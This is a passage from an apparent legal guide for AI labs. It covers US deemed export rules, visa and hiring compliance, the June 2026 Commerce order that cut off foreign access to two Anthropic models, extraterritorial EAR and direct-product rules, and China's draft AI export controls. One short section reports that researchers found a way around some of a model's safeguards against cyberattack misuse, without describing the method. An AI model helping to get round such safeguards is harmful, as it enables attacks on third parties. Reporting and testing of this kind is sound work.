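The check on a person's employer is separate from the check on nationality and can lead to the opposite result. A Chinese citizen who works only for the American lab does not count as listed merely because their former university is on the Entity List. A French professor visiting from a listed university might raise a licensing problem, even though France is a close US ally.

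Sharing technology with a visiting professor who still works for a university on the Entity List may amount to sharing it with the university. This is most likely if the visit is part of a joint project or the professor will take the results home. Many Entity List entries require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The lab could then need a licence to share unpublished training code or closed weights with the professor, even though it could share them with almost anyone else without one. The exemption for chip technology does not remove this requirement, because it applies to a different one.

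The lab should therefore ask visitors, secondees and part-time staff about their other current employers and who is paying for the visit. A degree from a listed university is a weaker sign, because it does not by itself make someone a current representative of the university.

The lab should also search three other lists, all named in the grandfather clause of section 742.6. The Unverified List contains parties whose reliability BIS has not been able to confirm. The Military End-User List covers organisations with military ties in certain countries, and the Denied Persons List covers people and companies that have lost their export privileges. Individuals can appear on some of these lists, so the lab has to search for the employee's name as well as the employer's.

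The rules on subsidiaries are unsettled. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed organisations to companies in which they own at least half the shares. Under this rule, a lab would have to research who owns a visitor's employer as well as look up the employer's name. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

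In December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's restrictions, although a listed parent is still a reason to investigate. BIS has extended the suspension by only two months. A lab that expects a visitor from a Chinese company in spring 2027 should look up the company's owners now, because the visit could need a licence by then.

### Applying for a licence

If an employee needs a licence, the lab applies through BIS's online system, the Simple Network Application Process. BIS estimates in its notice on the Affiliates Rule that the application form takes about half an hour to complete. The supporting documents take much longer. The lab writes a letter that identifies the employee and the technology, describes what the employee will do with it and where, and explains how the lab will prevent the employee from accessing other controlled material. It normally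 attaches the employee's CV and details of their immigration status.

The request should be specific enough for officials to assess, for example by listing the process steps that one engineer needs. A request for "all semiconductor technology" is likely to prompt questions. The last part of the letter is in effect a technology control plan, meaning the site's written rules on who may have access to which controlled items.

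BIS usually consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Under a 1995 executive order, the government should decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took an average of 38 days to process licence applications of all kinds and refused about 2% of them. Processing slowed badly in 2025, when thousands of applications stalled, so a lab should not rely on the 2023 average when setting a start date.

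When BIS has broken down deemed export licences by nationality, Chinese citizens have been the largest group, with Iranians, Indians and Russians also prominent. These figures are a poor guide to whether a particular person needs a licence, because they reflect how many engineers from each country work in the United States as well as how strict the rules are, and they leave out everyone whose work was exempt.

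An employee who needs a licence can start work before it arrives, as long as the lab keeps the controlled technology away from them. A licence usually comes with conditions and covers only the technology it describes, so a promotion or a new project may require another application.

Many employers have to consider these questions earlier, when they sponsor a visa. Form I-129, the petition for a temporary foreign worker, has included an export control certification since 2011. The certification applies to H-1B visas for specialist workers, the similar H-1B1 visas for Chileans and Singaporeans, L-1 visas for transfers within a company and O-1A visas for people of extraordinary ability. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the State Department's weapons rules, and states whether the worker will need a licence. If so, it promises to keep the worker away from the technology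 until it has the licence.

The employer signs the I-129 petition under penalty of perjury, so the lawyer preparing it needs an accurate description of the job from the research team. The certification does not cover every foreign employee. For example, a graduate working on a student visa has no I-129 petition, but the deemed export rules still apply to them.

### What a lab may ask job applicants

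Hiring only US citizens for sensitive jobs would be illegal in most cases. A federal statute, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate in hiring by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders. The EAR's definition of a foreign person refers to the same statute, so employers need no deemed export licence for the people the statute protects.

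The statute allows discrimination that another law, a regulation or a government contract requires. The EAR seldom require it, because they restrict access to technology rather than whom a company may employ. An advertisement that says "US citizens only, due to export controls" is therefore unlawful in most cases, and it misstates what export controls require.

The ban on citizenship-status discrimination in hiring does not cover people on temporary visas, so a lab may generally reject such applicants to avoid applying for a licence. But federal law also forbids discriminating against them by national origin. A lab that rejects everyone born in China, including those who are now Canadian citizens, risks breaking that law, and the deemed export rules would not support its decision.

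The way an employer collects the information can also be illegal. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle a US Justice Department case about its export control checks. The department said the company had combined those checks with its verification of new employees' right to work, and had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport, which neither check required.

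It is safer to keep the two processes apart, with different forms and preferably different staff. For a job that involves controlled technology, the lab can ask every candidate the same yes-or-no question: are you a US citizen, a US permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum? It should not ask which one applies. The lab needs foreign citizenships and permanent residencies, with dates, only from candidates who answer "no", and it can usually wait until it has made an offer to ask for them.

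## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

Under the ordinary rules, a foreign engineer in San Francisco rarely needs a licence to use an AI model, or even to handle its closed weights. For part of June 2026, the Commerce Department changed this for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter to the company.

The order was the first "is-informed" letter used to cut off access to an AI model. In such a letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for stated transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule, and the department does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips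 and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and broader public restrictions have often followed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic gave officials a preview soon afterwards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

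The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, and the Miami Herald reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

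A second letter, on 26 June, allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on 30 June.

| Who | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
| Trusted partners' foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
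| Other foreign persons | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models | No licence needed |
| US citizens and permanent residents | No licence needed, but both models off | No licence needed, but Fable 5 still off | No licence needed |

The withdrawal had conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter includes no criteria for reinstating the requirement and no right of appeal.

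### Why the government says it acted

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with a detailed public defence of the order by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness, that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were the last resort. A senior official made a similar complaint to Fox Business, blaming the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

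Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, as the place where such assessments happen.

There is a decent argument for acting quickly and in private. If a widely used model can help attackers, they could keep using it during the months it takes to make a public rule, and publishing the evidence might show them how. But the government has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity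 executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

How the dispute ended doesn't settle who was right. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the Center tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. That fits both the government's claim that Anthropic could have fixed the problem when asked and Anthropic's view that a narrow weakness called for a repair rather than a worldwide ban.

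### Military intelligence and the named countries

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* lists Russia, China and Venezuela among those countries.

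One objection is that the letter covered all foreign nationals, so a Canadian lawyer in Toronto needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Commerce's best defence of the order's breadth is the risk of diversion. A foreign intelligence service would hide its identity and location when signing up, and Anthropic had conceded that it could not tell who its users were, so a licence requirement for China and Russia alone might have stopped very little. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use.

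The diversion argument is much stronger for anonymous customers than for employees, because Anthropic knows who its staff are and could have screened them individually. Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later, which suggests that it did not regard all of them as an unacceptable risk.

Section 744.22 also applies only to items subject to the EAR. Harvard Law Review suggests that the section might not apply because Anthropic had already made the software widely available. This argument looks weak, since selling access to a model is not the same as publishing it.

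### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section expressly says Commerce can impose these controls by informing a person that a licence is required, so Commerce was entitled to use a letter. The power does not depend on military-intelligence users in particular countries, so it better suits a worldwide order. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used it before.

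The difficulty is that the statute provides for the government to first identify these technologies through a process that involves several agencies and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That is a fair description of how BIS handles these letters, but it does not explain how the two models came to count as an emerging technology under the statute, which makes the process the weak point in the government's case on this ground.

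### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both grounds apply only if there is an export, reexport or transfer. Someone in London who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and BIS had treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules in its three advisory opinions on cloud computing. Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating API access as a "release" of the model, which would be a new position.

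According to the Harvard Law Review, this is hard to reconcile with BIS's own 2016 rule, under which merely being able to access technology does not count as receiving it. The user has to learn something about the technology itself, and a chat user sees neither the model's weights nor its code.

Commerce could answer that users can extract a great deal from a hosted model by "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, and the drafters of the object code rule did not have that in mind.

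Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that the model's answers are the exports. The EAR control some information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber tool could qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only certain answers, and the letter named the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

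Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both say that model weights are, or probably are, technology, so giving a foreign colleague direct access to them is a release in the ordinary sense. Commerce's legal position is therefore strongest against the foreign researchers who work on the model itself, the people an AI lab most needs to employ.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House in January 2026 that would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks it, but one chamber's vote does little to establish what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. The bill's definition of cloud services includes managed services for operating an AI model, so it could give BIS authority over access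 to American models, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. If it became law in that form, it would largely remove the strongest objection to the June letter.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while a customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged it in court. Legion is an American company that was building Fable 5 into software for drafting legal documents and managing cases. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion employs developers who work from Canada. On 23 June Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction (The Next Web (2026)).

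Legion's main claim is that no statute gave Commerce this power. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a US agency. A challenger therefore has to show that the agency exceeded its authority, not just that it decided badly.

The company also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion's third argument is that Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". This argument would matter mainly if the government changed its legal basis, because the letter relied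 on export control law.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on these arguments. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and US courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to undo. They make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily and could easily start again, and Commerce's reserved right to reimpose the requirement would help Legion argue for that exception. For now, a lab has to plan around a power that the government claims and no court is known to have rejected.

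### Other developers and the missing procedure

No later letter of this kind to another AI developer has become public, but others may have been sent, since Commerce keeps the letters private. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

The order has affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any known order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its main products overnight is likely to feel pressure to comply with such a request.

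The executive order gave officials 60 days to write the scheme's rules. The White House said in August that it had met the deadline, but it kept the tests and the threshold for covered models secret (The Next Web). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect a London lab whose work depends on a British government body testing American models before release.

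In August, five senators asked for public standards, a way for companies to respond to the evidence, and protection for foreign employees who pose no risk (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). BIS might have used its November rule to set out a position on models, but the new restrictions in the rule's summary concern advanced chips and data centres. The only step in the summary that affects models is the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

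Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route through ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. BIS replaces the Y with a letter for the kind of item, such as D for software. In January 2020 it used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it.

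This route is quick and public. BIS could describe the models by their abilities instead of naming a company. A lab could then read the entry and work out which staff it affected. The entry would not settle the argument about remote access, because classifying a model does not make every output an export.

### What a lab should take from this when choosing a site

None of the four jurisdictions would have protected a lab's access to the two models. Lutnick's licence requirement covered exports, reexports and transfers, including deemed exports and deemed reexports, to any destination or to a foreign person anywhere, according to 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's copy of his letter. A British engineer in London, who is normally outside the deemed reexport rule there, therefore needed to be covered by a licence, as an Iranian colleague did. A second nationality would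 have exempted either of them only if it was American.

A site outside the United States is more exposed to an order like this because most of its staff will be foreign persons. In San Francisco, citizens and green card holders could in principle have kept using the models. This made no difference in June because Anthropic had no way to separate them from everyone else. It could matter next time if American developers start checking nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises those developers' customers to consider whether they need such checks too.

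Whether people regained access also depended on their employer. Anthropic described the partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at one of them could use the model again, even though an American at an unlisted research lab could not. A lab that depends on American models should therefore ask its suppliers how they would choose such partners and whether an organisation based in London or Singapore could qualify.

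A lab that checked the control list on 11 June would have found no warning, because the entry for model weights was unenforced and nothing on the list mentioned access to a hosted model. The lab can still limit the damage. Spencer Fane recommends contracts that require the supplier to give notice of any export control action and that cover government-ordered suspensions. A second developer's model would keep ordinary coding and office work going, though that developer, if also American, could receive a letter too. Open weights the lab has already downloaded are safer, because published weights are outside the EAR.

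Substitute models are less useful to researchers who study one particular closed model. A safety team that loses access to Fable 5 halfway through testing cannot finish the experiment on another model. The team can run the tests that need live access first and, where its contract allows, save prompts, answers and measurements as it goes. If the developer has lent the lab a copy of the weights, the lab should also be able to lock that copy within an hour or two, because Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane.

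## US and Chinese rules that follow technology and staff to other countries

A lab in London, Paris or Singapore may have to follow US and Chinese export rules as well as those of its host country. The EAR apply to American goods, software and technology in any country, and a separate US rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. China also controls technology that leaves the country, and its law covers some transfers by Chinese citizens to foreigners.

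### When an item abroad is still subject to the EAR

Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item outside the United States is subject to the EAR if it is of US origin, contains more than a set share of controlled American content, or is a "direct product" of certain American technology. Anything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, whoever made it. If a London lab keeps an unencrypted backup of its own code on a server in Virginia, downloading it to London is an export, though it rarely needs a licence.

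US-origin items stay subject to the EAR indefinitely, whatever their value. This includes closed weights that a Californian company lends to a Paris lab, however many times they change hands.

Origin is harder to establish for a lab's own software, which often combines work from several countries. Part 734 does not specify how much foreign work turns an American program into a foreign-made one. It also does not address code that an American AI model writes on a US server for a user in London. The same uncertainty applies to closed American weights that a British team has fine-tuned. It is safer to treat all three as American until a lawyer has looked at them. As long as they are EAR99, this requires little more than checking recipients and end uses.

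For items that are clearly foreign-made, BIS sets two limits on American content. The 10% limit applies to all destinations. A more generous limit of 25% applies to every country except a few under the heaviest US sanctions, such as Cuba and Iran. China is not one of those, so the 25% limit normally applies to it. The share is:

controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

"Controlled" content here means only American content that would itself need a licence for the destination because of its classification, so most EAR99 content does not count when the destination is China. BIS tells exporters to ignore part 744 of the EAR, which includes the Entity List rules, when they identify controlled content.

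A lab can usually send a program made in London to a Chinese university on the Entity List without a US licence, even if the program contains an American library classified as EAR99, because the program is not subject to the EAR. Sending the library by itself could require a licence.

Under BIS's guidelines, American technology and source code that the lab uses only to design or produce foreign-made goods or software do not count as American content in the finished item.

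Some items have no minimum threshold. Foreign encryption technology is subject to the EAR if it incorporates any amount of American technology in ECCN 5E002. Similar exceptions cover certain powerful computers and chipmaking equipment.

### A worked example of the 25% test

Suppose a London lab has written a manual for making a specialised robot sensor and wants to send it to a partner in Shanghai. The manual is worth £2 million and draws on three sets of American technology:

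| American content | Value | Licence needed for China? | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process notes for the sensor | £360,000 | Yes | £360,000 |
| Test procedures on the control list | £140,000 | No | £0 |
| EAR99 assembly notes | £200,000 | No | £0 |

Controlled American content makes up 18% of the manual's value (£360,000 ÷ £2,000,000). This is below the 25% threshold, so the American content does not make the manual subject to the EAR when it goes to Shanghai. If the lab had counted all the American material, it would have got 35% and wrongly concluded that the manual was subject to the EAR.

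For Cuba, controlled American content would make up about 35% of the manual, because nearly all American items need a licence to go there. That would be far above the 10% limit.

The result also depends on the valuation, because the share stays within the limit only if the manual is worth at least £1.44 million. BIS wants fair market prices, but unpublished technology may have no obvious market. The lab can then use another reliable method, such as comparable sales or the cost of production plus profit. It must keep a record of how it reached the figure.

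For technology, unlike goods or software, the lab must also send BIS a one-time report before it relies on either limit. In the report, the lab must describe the technology, give its value and explain the valuation. Because the share in this example is over 10%, the lab must also name the destination country, but it need not name the partner or say what the partner will do with the manual. If BIS has not responded within 30 days, the lab can go ahead. If BIS raises questions in that time, the lab must wait until BIS confirms the calculation.

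The same calculation should apply if a Chinese colleague reads the manual in London, since the EAR define a deemed reexport as a type of reexport.

### Direct products of American technology

A foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts. BIS's foreign direct product rules cover items made abroad directly with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made that way. Each rule also has conditions about the type of item, where it is going or who will receive it.

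One of the rules could cover the sensor manual. It applies to an item bound for China or another country in Group D:1 if the item is itself controlled for national security reasons and is the direct product of American technology for which BIS requires a written assurance from the recipient. The lab should ask its American supplier whether BIS requires that assurance for the process notes.

Of the direct product rules, the one for advanced computing affects AI labs most. Under it, a chip made in Taiwan can need US permission. In the April 2026 text, the rule covered such chips wherever they were going. Suppliers can certify in writing that an item would be subject to the EAR in future transactions that meet the conditions of a direct product rule. A lab that buys servers should ask for this certificate, although BIS does not regard it as a complete check.

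The AI Diffusion Rule treated chips as equipment in a plant that produces weights, and so extended US export controls to weights trained abroad on American chips. BIS has ended that rule, but some of the rules for Entity List organisations, including one that covers Huawei and its listed affiliates, use similar wording and are not limited to items on the control list. If BIS still considers a cluster of American-designed chips to be a plant, closed weights trained on such a cluster in London could become subject to the EAR when Huawei is the customer. BIS has not publicly applied the rules this way. The risk is worth checking before dealing with such a customer, but it does not mean that every British model is subject to the EAR.

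BIS can also tell a company directly that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under these rules and need a licence. It can do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Other companies might never hear about such a notice, as with the letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Sharing American technology with third-country staff

At a foreign site, showing controlled American technology to a colleague from a third country is a deemed reexport under section 734.14, unless an exemption in section 734.20 applies. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports* says that remote access also counts, but that most of the university's research involves no deemed reexports because the technology is not subject to these controls. The same will be true of most work at an AI lab.

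BIS first published the exemptions as guidance in 2013 and moved them into the regulations in 2016, according to its *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. They all apply only if the site received the technology lawfully, whether under a licence or licence exception or because no licence was needed.

Under the simplest exemption, the site can share the technology with an employee if the American supplier could send it to that employee's country without a licence or under a licence exception. The site has to know the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The exemption doesn't require a particular type of contract, so it can cover visitors and students.

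Another exemption covers employees who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes the United Kingdom, most EU members, Japan and India. It can apply even if exporting the technology to the employee's country would need a licence. The release must take place entirely inside an A:5 country or the United States. Singapore is not in the group, so a German engineer could use this exemption in London but not in Singapore. Someone with both French and Chinese citizenship could not use it in either place, although the simpler exemption might still cover them if their French citizenship is more recent.

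A Chinese or Russian employee will usually need the exemption for other nationals. The release must take place in the country where the site operates, or in the United States, and the employer must have effective procedures to prevent diversion. It must also satisfy one further condition. The choices available everywhere are a security clearance from the host government or the employer's own screening programme, and some hosts have an extra option:

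| Site | Exemption for A:5 nationals | Extra option for other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | US–UK arrangement on military technology |
| Netherlands | Yes | Dutch arrangement on military technology |
| Most other EU countries | Yes | None |
| Singapore | No | None |

The British and Dutch options will rarely help an AI lab, because they are for organisations that already implement special terms under the State Department's rules on military technology, and because few Chinese citizens are likely to hold a British or Dutch security clearance. Most labs would therefore have to rely on screening.

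Under BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, the employer screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries in Group D:5 and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The employer also needs a written security plan. It must keep the screening records for five years or as long as the employee works there, whichever is longer, and give them to BIS on request for law enforcement purposes.

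BIS says nationality alone does not bar anyone from access. But an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise. These contacts include regular travel to a D:5 country, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, this list could cover a Chinese engineer who phones her parents in Chengdu every week. The regulation makes no exception for family, so a lab that wants to rely on screening for Chinese staff should ask BIS how it treats ordinary family ties.

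The exemptions for A:5 nationals and for other nationals cover only "permanent and regular" employees. Staff must be employed for at least a year. Contractors qualify if they have a long-term relationship with the lab, work for it full time and exclusively, follow its directions and sign a non-disclosure certificate. A visiting student from Beijing would not normally qualify, nor would a contractor who spends two days a week at a university.

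Section 734.20 applies only to organisations outside the United States, so a foreign site can sometimes give a Chinese specialist more access than a US site can. For example, the specialist may need a licence to read notes on gate-all-around chips in San Francisco, but the lab can share those notes in London without another US licence if it obtained them lawfully and the specialist passes the screening.

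### What US persons may not do abroad

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the activities of "US persons", even when no American item is involved. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons anywhere in the world, so an American who moves to London and becomes British is still a US person. It also covers companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, such as the London branch of an American lab. A separate British subsidiary is generally not a US person, though its American staff are.

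A US person needs a licence to support work on nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, and to support certain military-intelligence users and uses in countries including China and Russia. Support includes performing a contract, service or job that the person knows may help such work.

For example, a London lab might agree to improve its own British-made model for a customer that turns out to work for Chinese military intelligence. If the model is not subject to the EAR, a British engineer on the project might need only whatever permission British law requires, but an American engineer would also need a BIS licence. The 10% and 25% limits would not exempt her, because they only determine whether an item is subject to the EAR, and section 744.6 restricts her own activities.

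The section also restricts US persons' help for factories in China that make advanced chips. However, it excludes individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in the partner countries in Groups A:5 and A:6, unless a parent company from China or another D:5 country owns most of the company. The exclusion would normally cover an American at an independent lab in London or Singapore, but not one who also consults privately for a Chinese chipmaker.

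BIS can also write to a US person individually and require a licence for a particular activity. A foreign site should therefore know which of its staff are US persons and be able to take them off a project quickly. Managers should not ask a US person to approve or arrange work that the person could not legally do, since facilitating it can count as support.

### The May 2025 guidance on training models

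On 13 May 2025, the day it began to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also warned about the risks of using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A company that breaks the export rules in doing so may face penalties.

In its guidance, BIS was particularly concerned about training models for, or on behalf of, organisations headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It said it might add a foreign company to the Entity List for such training even if the company had not broken any US rule. It also reminded US persons that helping with such training can need a licence under section 744.6.

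The threat of listing matters most to a foreign lab, which might otherwise conclude that BIS could not reach a project with no American software or staff. If BIS listed the lab, its suppliers would need licences to send it chips or closed weights, and BIS often refuses such licences. A lab that depends on both could hardly continue its research.

It is hard to say which projects would lead to a listing. A general-purpose model can help with many military tasks, so almost any large training run for a Chinese customer "could" support military intelligence. But BIS tied its warning to training on behalf of someone else. Neither publishing a safety paper with a Chinese co-author nor testing a Chinese model for dangerous abilities fits that description. Fine-tuning a model for a Chinese company comes closer, so the lab should find out who owns the company and who its customers are before it starts.

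In the guidance, BIS also warned that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risks violating US export controls. This is probably because of the direct product rules, since the makers may have used American design software or equipment without permission. A European lab that accepts a Chinese partner's offer to run a joint experiment on Ascend chips could therefore risk violating US controls, even if every other part of the experiment is Chinese or European.

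### China's two systems

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technology and services. It applies when these items are sent from China to another country, and also when Chinese citizens, companies or other organisations provide them to foreign organisations or individuals. A Chinese engineer who gives a controlled design to a British colleague in Beijing may therefore need permission, even if the design stays in China.

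This resembles the US deemed export rule, except that the Chinese provision depends on the nationality of the person providing the technology rather than the person receiving it.

The law does not limit the provision on Chinese citizens to transfers inside China. Read literally, the provision would require a Chinese citizen in London to get the Chinese government's permission before giving a controlled item to her British employer. A narrower reading is that it covers transfers to foreigners in China, which a rule limited to items leaving the country would miss.

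China's October 2025 measures on rare earths partly support the wider reading. They included a ban on Chinese citizens helping foreign rare earth operations without permission, so the ministry is willing to regulate Chinese citizens' work abroad. But it wrote an express rule for this, which might have been unnecessary if the general law already covered such work.

According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the October 2025 measures also extended Chinese jurisdiction to some items made abroad with controlled Chinese materials or technology, much like the American content and direct product rules. The following month, China suspended the measures until 10 November 2026 under a trade truce with the United States. A lab with a hardware team should check whether the suspension still applies before it buys magnets or chipmaking materials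 that the measures might cover.

The second system matters more for AI. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the commerce ministry publishes a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The catalogue first appeared in 2001 and changes fairly often. The ministry added battery manufacturing technology in July 2025, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

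The catalogue already covered some AI before the latest draft, such as technology for spoken interaction with computers. In December 2022 the ministry proposed to narrow that entry to Chinese and minority languages, as Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) explains. The ministry also says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### The draft of 16 October 2026

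On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the AI entries cover large language models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other proposed bans, including bans on the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and on agents for critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be in the restricted category, so exporters would need a licence for it.

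The core technology of a large language model would also be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine:

- training used at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American entry for weights;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
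- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The entries on agents are also technical. One covers systems that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with specified rates of accuracy and success. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together at once.

荣 lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. ERNIE 5.0 is the most exposed to the new controls because its weights are unpublished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and meets the ranking test instead, but its developer has published the weights.

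The draft exempts technology that a developer has already made public, for instance as open source or in a paper, according to Yicai Global. But the ministry treats a model's first release as an export that qualifies for automatic licensing, and says in answers to reporters, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, that approval should be almost immediate. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

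The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as a transfer, but using a Chinese model through an API, website or app would not.

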